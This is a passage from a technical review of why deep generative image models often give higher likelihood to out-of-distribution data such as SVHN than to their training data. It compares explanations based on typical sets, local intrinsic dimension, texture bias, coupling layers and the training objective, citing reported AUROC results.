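| CelebA / SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet / SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

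Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can, in some sense, distinguish outliers from their training data, since one can build a working test out of them. The last column weakens that conclusion, because the linear model beats the deep ones on five of the six pairs, and it surely has no concept of a house number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its success suggests these data sets differ mostly in low-level ways.

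They therefore built harder comparisons. One used CIFAR-10 as training data and, as outliers, only the CIFAR-100 classes that contain no vehicles and no animals except insects. The white-noise test scored 0.58 there with the deep model and 0.60 with the linear one. Applying the linear test to what a VAE failed to reconstruct raised the score to 0.84. On synthetic images in which the outliers differed less from the training data, the white-noise test had no consistent advantage over plain likelihood.

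One of their results conflicts with earlier evidence. Their linear model corresponds to a multivariate Gaussian, and its plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But Just and Ghosal's full-covariance Gaussian separated the same two sets perfectly, in the right direction. A plausible reason is that even a little noise or smoothing before fitting would remove most of the penalty for deviating in directions where photographs hardly vary. Either way, whether a Gaussian shows the inversion seems to depend on details unrelated to what the images depict.

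### A thin ridge of high density

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, propose that the region of high density is a thin ridge containing hardly any probability. This ridge lies away from the centre of the distribution, which is where density is high in the Gaussian example.

They illustrate this with two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main one, which represents the training data, is a flat disc with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller one, w, in the third. The other is far away and shaped like a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and w in the other two. The needle has a small share δ of the probability, and the density at its centre is about δσ/w times that at the disc's centre. With σ = 1, w = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density is about ten times higher at the needle's centre,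 but only one sample in a thousand comes from the needle.

The effect can be far larger for images. If the ridge is ten times narrower than the main distribution in 100 directions, it can have ten billion times the density with only 10⁻⁹⁰ of the probability. Placing that probability there adds practically nothing to the forward KL.

This also accounts for the asymmetry between data sets. If the outliers varied in more directions than the training data, a high density across all of them would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them. A model can therefore assign high density to outliers without generating them only if they vary in fewer directions. The geometry doesn't explain why house numbers in particular get high density. Kamkari and colleagues point to the local image features that flows rely on.

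The number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay on the set is called its local intrinsic dimension (LID). For a circle drawn on a plane it is 1. To estimate it for a flow, they take the Jacobian of the map from noise to image and compute its singular values, which measure how far the image moves for a small step in each of d perpendicular directions. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ. (An invertible map has no singular values of exactly zero, so without a cut-off the answer would always be d.)

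For a diffusion model, the LID can be estimated by adding a little random noise to each of many copies of the image and recording the direction in which the network would correct each copy. Near a thin set, the corrections point straight back towards the set, so the number of independent directions among them estimates how many dimensions the set lacks. Subtracting that number from d gives the LID.

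They choose the cut-off τ without using any outliers, by making the average estimate for 80 training images match the one from local principal component analysis, which is based on the spread of each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was about 0.73 with either of two fixed cut-offs and 0.936 with the calibrated one.

The detector accepts an input only if both its log-likelihood and its LID are above their thresholds. It rejects an input with low likelihood as an outlier, as in Bishop's rule. It also rejects an input with high likelihood but low LID, because that combination indicates a ridge where density is high but probability is small. The table gives AUROCs for a flow.

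| Training data / outliers | Likelihood alone | LID alone | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

A diffusion model gave similar results, with the AUROC rising from 0.064 to 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gains were much smaller for more complex outliers. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.655 against CelebA and from 0.521 to 0.562 against CIFAR-100.

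On all four pairs in the table, the combined rule does exactly as well as the better of its two parts. This is partly because of how Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC. For every false-alarm rate, they choose the pair of thresholds that works best on the outliers themselves. Setting either threshold low enough removes its effect, so the combination can hardly do worse than likelihood alone or LID alone. Someone deploying the detector would have to fix both thresholds in advance and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

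The ridge account predicts the low LIDs for MNIST and SVHN. But they would also be low if the estimate only reflected how plain an image is, so detection results alone can't confirm the geometry. Kamkari and colleagues caution that, on images, their estimator for diffusion models gives very different values than established methods do. They suggest that it works anyway because only the ranking matters.

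### Objections to the typical-set hypothesis

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set hypothesis. They interpret it as a claim about the data distribution p, not the model. Under this interpretation, images of house numbers lie where CIFAR-10's true density is high but its probability is small, so a detector should check whether an input belongs to p's typical set.

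This hypothesis requires the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN to overlap, because p has to give house numbers some density. Zhang and colleagues find that implausible, since they wouldn't expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10's distribution even with infinitely many samples, though they concede that the assumption is untestable. Even a rare overlap, such as a photograph of a truck that happens to be a close-up of the number on its side, wouldn't give house numbers a *higher* density than ordinary photographs, which the hypothesis also requires.

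An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that outliers can have a high true density, at least in an artificial case. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, which let them calculate a lower bound on the true likelihood. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, which moves them towards the centre of the Gaussian shell. These outliers had higher likelihood under both the VAE and a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of its samples, so the PixelCNN++'s high likelihoods were correct. But Wang and colleagues chose these outliers to produce the effect, and nothing shows that house numbers are related to CIFAR-10 in the same way.

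Zhang and colleagues prove that if an outlier has a positive probability of landing in p's support, every test has a non-zero chance of error, but that chance can be negligible. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and another with 80% of its variance overlap everywhere, but a single cut-off on the distance from the centre tells their samples apart with roughly one error in 100,000.

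They also find it odd that, when the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one. They treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitted a second Glow to 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA faces as outliers slightly better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). A wrong model can do better because p(x) alone is generally not the best score. For a known outlier distribution u, the best score is the ratio p(x)/u(x), and some errors in p will happen to bring it closer to that ratio.

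Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails is less probable by a factor of 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. The typical set consists of sequences with close to 75 heads, so it excludes the most probable one. Replacing one sequence in the set, such as 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. If sets are chosen for being small and probable, the new one is a better choice, and 100 heads would then count as normal. Le Lan and Dinh similarly point out that, for a density, infinitely many different regions hold 95% of the probability.

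What sets the typical set apart is that its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should care about that. The best answer appeals to the alternatives. Someone who sees 100 heads has good grounds to suspect a coin that always lands heads, which would make the sequence about three trillion times more probable. No comparably simple alternative favours one jumbled sequence over another. But this answer depends on an assumption about what outliers look like, and it counts against the typical set too. Anyone would be suspicious of 75 heads followed by 25 tails, and the typical set includes that sequence. (A test for correlations, like the white-noise test, would catch it.)

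The test by Nalisnick and colleagues concerns the *model's* typical set, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Glow gives every image a positive density, so house numbers could have zero density under p and still lie in a region where the model has high density and little probability. The supports of the two data sets then don't have to overlap, and the objections about overlap no longer apply. The typical-set explanation is also no longer an alternative to model error, because the model has put density where the data have none.

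However, the model's own samples seem to be evidence against this reply. Kamkari and colleagues found that flows usually give their generated images lower likelihood than both real training data and outliers. Their MNIST flow ranked real digits above clothing every time, with an AUROC of 1.000, but ranked its own generated digits below clothing almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.007. These low likelihoods seem to suggest that poor fit is to blame, since a perfect model would give real and generated digits the same distribution of likelihoods, though Kamkari and colleagues cite them as evidence against that explanation.

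It also means that the model's typical set, where its samples fall, can exclude the real data. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy from model samples, as the definition requires, detection mostly got worse. With the Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test went from flagging every batch of 25 NotMNIST images to flagging none. The version that works compares an input's likelihood with those of real training images. Zhang and colleagues argue that it works by correcting for a known error in the model.

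## Do the models learn textures rather than objects?

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. A model that learns this from pictures of dogs and trucks can also use it to predict the pixels of a house number, and its predictions will be better because house numbers have larger smooth areas. If most of an image's likelihood comes from this kind of prediction, the object in the picture has little effect on the likelihood, and the model can assign a high likelihood to a house number without mistaking it for a truck.

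### How much of the likelihood is local?

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) compared Glow's likelihood with a crude substitute. The substitute takes the difference between each pixel's value and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and uses a histogram to estimate how common that difference is. Adding up the log-probabilities over an image gives a score with almost no information about shapes. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, this score's rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83. The likelihoods of small Glow networks trained only on 8 × 8 patches had a correlation above 0.95 with those of the full Glow.

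Glow models ranked images in nearly the same order whichever dataset they were trained on. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that both CIFAR sets come from. The likelihoods from every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.96. This helps explain why the inversion disappears when the datasets swap roles. A Glow trained on SVHN ranks house numbers above photographs, but so does a Glow trained on photographs. The SVHN model's excellent AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what house numbers look like.

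These correlations don't prove that smoothness causes the high scores, since smooth images differ from rough ones in other ways. A more direct test used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, with amplitudes giving each wave's strength and phases giving its position. When the amplitudes of one image are combined with the phases of another, people mostly see the objects in the second image. But the mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of images sharing its amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of images sharing its phases. So Glow's score hardly depends on what people recognise. The experiment can't separate smoothness from variance, though, because the amplitudes determine both.

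### How a coupling layer predicts pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how a flow comes to reward smoothness. A mask divides the input of each coupling layer into visible values v, which the layer leaves alone, and hidden values h, which it changes:

h → (h + t(v)) · exp(s(v))

A network computes the shift t and the log-scaling s from v. The sum of the s values is the layer's volume term, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies h + t(v), and the noise density is low for large values. A large s therefore increases the likelihood only if h + t(v) is close to zero, so −t(v) must predict the hidden pixels h well.

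If the prediction errors are Gaussian with standard deviation ε, the best scaling is 1/ε, and halving the errors raises the log-likelihood by exactly one bit per hidden value. In the Glow model trained by Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN scored about 1.08 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10. Each layer usually changes only half of the values, so two layers that together cover the whole image would produce that gap if their errors on SVHN were slightly less than half as large as on CIFAR-10. A constant-volume flow can't increase its scaling for smoother images, but halving the errors still gains about 0.54 bits per hidden value because the outputs land closer to the peak of the noise distribution. This fits the finding that constant-volume Glow also shows the inversion.

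In the usual checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. The other common mask hides whole channels after the flow has rearranged the image so that each channel holds a coarser copy of it. The layer therefore still predicts pixels from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a small Real NVP trained on FashionMNIST. The model predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although its training data contained no digits, and its scaling was largest in plain backgrounds and patches of uniform colour.

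### Information that leaks between layers

They then removed the neighbouring pixels with a horizontal mask, which hides the top or bottom half of the image in alternate layers. In a flow with three such layers, the first predicted the bottom half badly, as expected, but the second and third made almost perfect predictions, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of an unfamiliar digit from the bottom alone. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

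It is less clear that this leak raises the likelihood. Let a and b be independent values with variance 1, one from each half of the image. The first layer can replace b with b + 10a. The second layer then predicts a as one tenth of that sum, with an error of only b/10, and multiplies the error by 10 to restore its variance. This adds log 10 to the log-likelihood. But the variance of b + 10a is far too large, so the third layer has to shrink it by a factor of 10, which subtracts log 10. An almost perfect prediction in one layer can therefore leave the total likelihood unchanged.

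### Changing the masks and the capacity

To test whether these mechanisms matter, Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVPs of the same size with three kinds of mask. With the checkerboard mask, the flow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihood to MNIST, and the flow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN. The horizontal mask narrowed both gaps but didn't reverse them. The cycle mask divides the image into quadrants and changes each one using only the previous quadrant, so leaked information has to pass through several layers before it can help predict the quadrant it came from. With this mask, FashionMNIST had higher likelihood than MNIST on average, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

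In another experiment, they kept the usual masks but restricted the network that computes s and t by passing its information through a narrow layer of l values. With l at 100, 50 or 10, the FashionMNIST flow gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. As l shrank, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed about the same. At l = 10, the network could no longer copy the pixels of a digit, and some of its predictions for digits looked like clothes. The CelebA flow also improved, but SVHN again received a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

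These are the best experiments on the mechanism because they change the model but not the data. Kirichenko and colleagues report the results as histograms, without AUROCs, so it is hard to tell how well the modified flows would detect outliers. Their unmodified Real NVP had an AUROC of 0.108 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.063 for CelebA against SVHN. Local prediction and leakage seem to be only part of the problem on the colour images, or else the changes didn't fully suppress them.

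### Without convolutions

Convolutions favour local patterns by design. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them in Glow with fully connected layers, in which every output can depend on every input, and trained this version on FashionMNIST. Its AUROC against MNIST was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version. Two convolutional models, one trained on FashionMNIST and the other on MNIST, ranked images similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation for the fully connected models was −0.2.

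The fully connected model also fit the data much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. Just and Ghosal had found that flows with a poorer fit to FashionMNIST detected MNIST better, so the fully connected model's gain could come from losing the preference for local patterns, from fitting badly, or from both.

Kim and colleagues showed that a flow without convolutions can still give outliers higher likelihood than its own data. They trained a fully connected Real NVP on principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of all the pixels. With 1,024 components, the AUROC was 0.126 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.067 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The flow can't predict a pixel from its neighbours when its inputs are principal components, but it can still give smooth images higher likelihood because they have small values in the components that represent fine detail. The texture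 explanation is therefore broader than the coupling-layer mechanism, which is only one way for a model to favour smooth images.

### What the models know about objects

Flows can still learn about objects, and one trained on CelebA had clearly learned what faces look like. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to convert images from several data sets into noise values, then replaced the values for a central square of 10 × 10 pixels with new random ones. When they ran the flow backwards, the rest of each image was almost unchanged, but a face appeared in the middle, even in pictures of house numbers.

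Schirrmeister and colleagues examined where this knowledge is in a Glow. Their network has three scales. After each of the first two, it sets aside part of its output as finished noise values, z₁ and z₂, and sends the rest on to a coarser scale. The last scale produces z₃. The log-likelihood is the sum of three contributions, each consisting of a latent term and a volume term:

log q(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x)

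Combining z₁ and z₂ from a house number with z₃ from a photograph and running the network backwards produced an image of the object in the photograph. In another test, adjusting z₁ and z₂ to maximize the likelihood while keeping z₃ fixed preserved the overall shape but blurred away the fine detail.

So z₃ largely determines the object, but c₁ and c₂ vary much more from image to image and therefore dominate the total. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the first scale alone gave an AUROC of 0.070 and the second 0.135, close to the 0.088 of the full likelihood. Between Glows trained on different data sets, the full likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99, but the c₃ contributions only 0.26. The last scale does seem to contain information specific to the training data, and Schirrmeister and colleagues use it in one of their proposed detectors. (The other compares the likelihoods from two models.)

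A flow can also become far more sensitive to the differences between data sets if it is trained to separate them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained Real NVPs to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another. Each flow separated its pair clearly, so these networks have enough capacity for the task. But the separation didn't extend to other outliers. A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

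### Tables of measurements

The texture explanation predicts that inversion should fade when the inputs are less correlated. Suppose that two pixels each have a variance of 1 in both the training data and smoother, unfamiliar data, but their correlation is 0.9 in the training data and 0.95 in the unfamiliar data. A Gaussian that matches the training data gives the unfamiliar data a log-likelihood 0.24 nats higher on average. If the training pixels are uncorrelated, the model's log-density depends only on how far each pixel is from its mean, so smoothness doesn't raise the average log-likelihood.

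Columns in a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, usually have weaker correlations than neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two tables from particle physics, with 15 and 50 features after filtering. They trained on one class of event and used the other as outliers. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 in the four tests, so outliers tended to get lower likelihoods, but the separation was far from perfect.

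Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 47 tables from the ADBench benchmark, and found inversion to be rare. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows, then tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. Their simple flow, an early constant-volume model called NICE, had a mean AUROC of 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for the best of the 13 rival detectors. The typicality test scored only 0.8184 with the same flow, which suggests that rejecting unusually high likelihoods does more harm than good when inversion is rare.

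They chose one setting for each method by its average AUROC over the 47 tables, which requires labelled anomalies that a real user might not have. This tuning helped some methods more than others. When each method instead used its best setting for each table, the flow's lead over the strongest other method shrank from 0.021 to 0.010.

Kim and colleagues define likelihood as failing on a table only if more than a share β of its rivals beat it and the smallest of their margins exceeds γ. They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and found no failures. Under this definition, one rival that barely beats likelihood can be enough to rule out a failure. But using the largest margin instead of the smallest would still give no failures, because no rival beat likelihood by more than 0.166 on any table. The plain definition leads to almost the same conclusion, since likelihood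 fell below 0.5 on only one table and below 0.6 on five.

Comparing likelihood only with rival detectors hides how often it is useless, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. Kim and colleagues also tested the flow on ten sets of image and text embeddings, which are lists of numbers a pretrained network produces to represent its input's content. Likelihood beat all six deep rivals on nine of the ten, but on embeddings of SVHN it won with an AUROC of only 0.584. On film reviews from IMDb it scored 0.501, no better than guessing, yet this doesn't count as a failure in the comparison because the best rival reached only 0.540.

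### Inputs that already encode meaning

Kirichenko and colleagues passed three image sets through EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which turned each image into an embedding of 1,792 numbers. They trained a Real NVP on the embeddings of each set and used the other two sets as outliers. The table compares the AUROCs with those of Real NVPs trained on pixels.

| Training data / outliers | Pixels | Embeddings |
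|---|---|---|
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The inversion disappears in every case, although the separation between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is still mediocre. We would expect this if pixel likelihoods fail because they mostly measure texture. But EfficientNet was trained on a large set of labelled photographs, and it may have largely separated the data sets before the flow was applied.

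Järve and colleagues asked whether likelihood fails in general or only on pixels. They trained a diffusion model, a stronger density model, on the features that a ResNet-18 classifier computes just before choosing a class. Pixel models trained on CIFAR-10 had been close to chance at detecting CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.524 for PixelCNN++. On the classifier's features, the diffusion model's likelihood reached 0.869 in one run. It averaged 0.933 against SVHN. The AUROC was lower, at 0.731, when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10.

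They also compared likelihood with six leading detectors from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, all using the same classifier. "Near" outliers resemble the training data more than "far" ones do, such as images of house numbers when the training data is CIFAR-10. The noise-end column uses only the log-density of the point where the input's path ends in noise, without the volume term. The last column uses an uncorrelated Gaussian fitted to the same features.

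| Training data, outliers | Best of six rivals | Diffusion likelihood | Noise-end density | Simple Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.906 | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.811 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.837 | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.939 | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 |

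On the two CIFAR datasets, likelihood scores within a few points of the best other method but never beats it. One of the strongest methods on CIFAR-10 measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, which is far easier than training a diffusion model.

On ImageNet-200, however, which has 200 classes of photographs, likelihood barely beats guessing against near outliers. The simple Gaussian does much better with the same features, so the features can't be the whole problem. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for so many classes, which is plausible, but they didn't test a larger one. Features that encode meaning seem to help a great deal, but a density model can still fit them badly.

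### Dimensions or correlations?

Kim and colleagues attribute the rarity of inversion in tables to fewer features (under 100 in most of them) and weaker correlations. Because tables differ from images in both ways at once, the 47 results can't be used to determine how much each contributes.

To measure correlation, they estimate a data set's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which its points really vary, and divide it by the number of features. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four example tables. But a low ratio may reflect a large number of features as much as strong correlation. They report that 82% of the tables on which likelihood ranked third or worse had a ratio below 0.5. Without the same percentage for the tables on which likelihood ranked first or second, this doesn't show that a low ratio goes with poor detection.

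The experiments that reduce the number of dimensions have a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues shrank images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels, Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.072 to 0.359, but shrinking an image also removes fine texture. Reducing the number of principal components from 1,024 to 512 lowered the AUROC for the same pair from 0.126 to 0.095. On the table with the most features, 1,555, likelihood did best with all of them.

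One synthetic experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of dimensionality. The ordinary data and the outliers were Gaussians with different means and the same entropy, in 10 to 15,000 dimensions. As the dimensions increased, the AUROC of NICE mostly fell towards 0.5, which means the model got worse at separating outliers from ordinary data but didn't systematically rank the outliers as more likely. The fall didn't happen when the networks inside the flow used a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers). Kim and colleagues sensibly don't attribute the fall to dimensionality alone.

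The EfficientNet embeddings are the best evidence that dimensionality isn't the whole explanation. They have more than half as many dimensions as the images, yet the AUROC for CelebA against SVHN rose from 0.063 to almost 1. Kirichenko and colleagues draw the same conclusion. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, because the embeddings also replaced colour values with features learned from labels.

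In theory, the number of dimensions and the correlation between them can each matter without the other. In the earlier example of a perfect Gaussian model and outliers with 80% of the variance, the outliers' advantage grows by 0.1 nats with each dimension, however strongly the dimensions are correlated, as long as the outliers have the same correlations as the training data. In the two-pixel example, the number of dimensions and the variances are fixed, and the advantage comes entirely from correlation. None of these studies tested this on real data by changing only how strongly the features are correlated while keeping their number and meaning fixed.

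## Is the training objective to blame?

Maximum likelihood, the training objective for nearly all the models in these experiments, is a plausible cause of likelihood inversion. It minimises the forward KL, which forbids zero probability on the data but only lightly penalises probability elsewhere. However, the forward KL doesn't determine which unfamiliar inputs receive this misplaced probability, and an inversion occurs only if enough of it falls on the outliers being tested.

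### What misplaced probability costs

In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis and colleagues repeat an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a model that is obviously bad. Take a good model q and a model w that produces only white noise, and mix them so that 99% of the samples are noise. For any image x,

log(0.01 q(x) + 0.99 w(x)) ≥ log(0.01 q(x)) = log q(x) − log 100

The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, below the good model's. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, a fiftieth of the gap between the reduced and full-size versions of Glow.

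*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) uses this argument against evaluating generative models by likelihood, on the grounds that the two models are hardly distinguishable when the data have many dimensions. They are hard to distinguish in bits per dimension, but the 4.61-nat loss doesn't shrink as dimensions are added. The mixture's log-likelihood is lower than its good component's by almost exactly this amount on every photograph. The loss is easy to miss only when the models being compared were trained separately. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same PixelCNN++ five times on FashionMNIST, the average log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 6 nats across the runs.

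The mixture generates very poor samples, but it detects outliers almost as well as the original model. White noise spreads its probability evenly over all 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images, so it gives each one a negative log-likelihood of 24,576 bits. The CIFAR-10 Glow averages 10,641 bits for photographs and 7,339 for house numbers, and adding the noise component barely changes either figure. For images of random values, the mixture lowers the figure from 48,455 bits to about 24,576, which is still far higher than for photographs. Theis and colleagues make a similar point about classification and filling in missing pixels. A real image is far more likely to have come from the good component than from the noise, so the mixture's predictions hardly differ from those of the good component alone.

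A much smaller amount of misplaced probability does more harm if fewer images share it. Suppose we mix the CIFAR-10 Glow with the Glow trained on SVHN and give the SVHN model a weight of 1%. Photographs lose at most 0.015 bits each. House numbers now score about 6,326 bits, so the inversion grows by roughly 1,000 bits per image.

The original inversion may have raised the forward KL by even less. In the rough calculation from the discussion of typical sets, house numbers received 10⁻³⁰⁷ of Glow's probability. Moving all of it back to the photographs would lower the forward KL by about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats, far below the rounding error of any training run.

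### A million real items and ten thousand outliers

Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the typical-set hypothesis and attribute the inversion to estimation error. They assume that CIFAR-10's true distribution never produces a house number, in which case any probability a model gives to one is an error. They then show that this error can be small.

In their example, the data consist of a million equally common items, and there are 10,000 outliers that never occur. The model takes 1% of the probability away from the real items and divides it equally among the outliers. Each real item now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each outlier one in a million, so every outlier is more probable than every real item, and the AUROC is 0. But 99% of the model's samples are still real items, and the average negative log-likelihood has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 outliers instead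 of 10,000, misplacing just 0.01% of the probability gives the same AUROC and raises the average negative log-likelihood by only 0.0001 nats.

For n real items and m outliers, the outliers get higher likelihoods than the real items once the share of probability misplaced on them exceeds m/(n + m). The entropies of the two sets are log n and log m, so the larger the entropy gap, the smaller the error needed to reverse the order. This is the entropy condition from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition, applied to two uniform distributions. The entropy and estimation-error explanations are therefore compatible, and they make the same prediction for simple outliers.

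The example applies to images only if the outliers occupy a much smaller part of image space than the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues admit that this is hard to establish, but they expect it because many more combinations of pixels produce a rough texture than a smooth one. In the extreme case, there are only about 17 million images of a single colour.

Held-out likelihood can't reveal the problem. The held-out images come from the same distribution as the training images, so the outliers affect the score only by reducing the log-likelihood of real items by 0.01 nats. Detecting that reduction requires knowing the best achievable score, which is the entropy of the data. This entropy is log 1,000,000 in the example but unknown for photographs.

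Looking at samples would reveal the problem with the model in the example, since one sample in a hundred is an outlier. It wouldn't reveal the problem with Glow if Glow gives house numbers a total probability of around 10⁻³⁰⁷. A model can therefore pass both of the usual checks on a generative model and still rank every outlier above every real image.

### Does maximum likelihood choose the outliers?

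Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the training likelihood doesn't determine the density a model assigns to outliers. They start with any model whose density has an upper limit, and any finite list of outliers. They draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the model's probability. They keep the density inside the balls, set it to zero everywhere else, and move the removed probability into small regions around the outliers. Shrinking these regions raises the density there without limit and leaves the training likelihood unchanged.

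The proof is correct, but the model it constructs is nothing like a trained network. It gives almost every held-out photograph a density of zero, so checking the held-out likelihood would rule it out. The example with a million items is more worrying because that model passes the held-out test. In both cases, something besides the objective must determine where the remaining probability goes. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the flow's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure, determine this.

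Zhang and colleagues give the objective a larger role. They argue that maximum likelihood favours overdispersed models when data are finite, because under the forward KL a model can't assign zero probability anywhere the data have some. An overdispersed model is more spread out than the data, so it has trouble learning where the data stop.

Finite data alone doesn't make maximum likelihood overestimate spread. If we fit a Gaussian to ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the maximum-likelihood variance averages 0.9, below the true value of 1. A very flexible model becomes narrower still and ends up as spikes on the training examples. However, choosing between models by held-out likelihood favours extra spread. If we estimate the mean from ten examples and can pick any variance, a variance of 1.1 gives the best expected held-out likelihood because it allows for the error in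 the mean. A model that is too simple for its data can also be overdispersed, like the single Gaussian fitted to two peaks.

Some evidence suggests that image models are overdispersed. Kamkari and colleagues found that flows usually gave their own samples lower likelihood than real images, as a Gaussian does when it is too wide for its data.

But overdispersion doesn't have to affect detection. Suppose again that the data are a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the outliers have 80% of its variance. Doubling the model's variance doesn't change the ranking of inputs, because the score still depends only on the distance from the centre. Overdispersion causes an inversion in the two-peak example because the extra probability fills the gap where the outliers are.

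### Training against known outliers

Changing the objective would help only if PixelCNN++ or Real NVP could represent a density that assigns low likelihood to images of house numbers. Three groups tested whether they could by penalising the model during training for assigning likelihood to outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their method Outlier Exposure. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, they took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for two more epochs with the help of 80 Million Tiny Images, from which they had removed the CIFAR images. The loss for an ordinary image x and an outlier y is

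max{0, N + NLL(x) − NLL(y)}

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and N is the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero once the outlier scores worse than the ordinary image by at least one unit per pixel.

They then tested the model on kinds of outlier that it had not been trained to reject. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of CIFAR-10 images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers. LSUN is a set of scene photographs, and the blobs are computer-generated shapes.

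| Outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| Noise with two possible values | 0.442 | 0.565 | 61.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| Places365 | 0.748 | 0.893 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 | 76.9% | 43.2% |
| Blobs | 0.932 | 0.995 | 17.2% | 1.3% |
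| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

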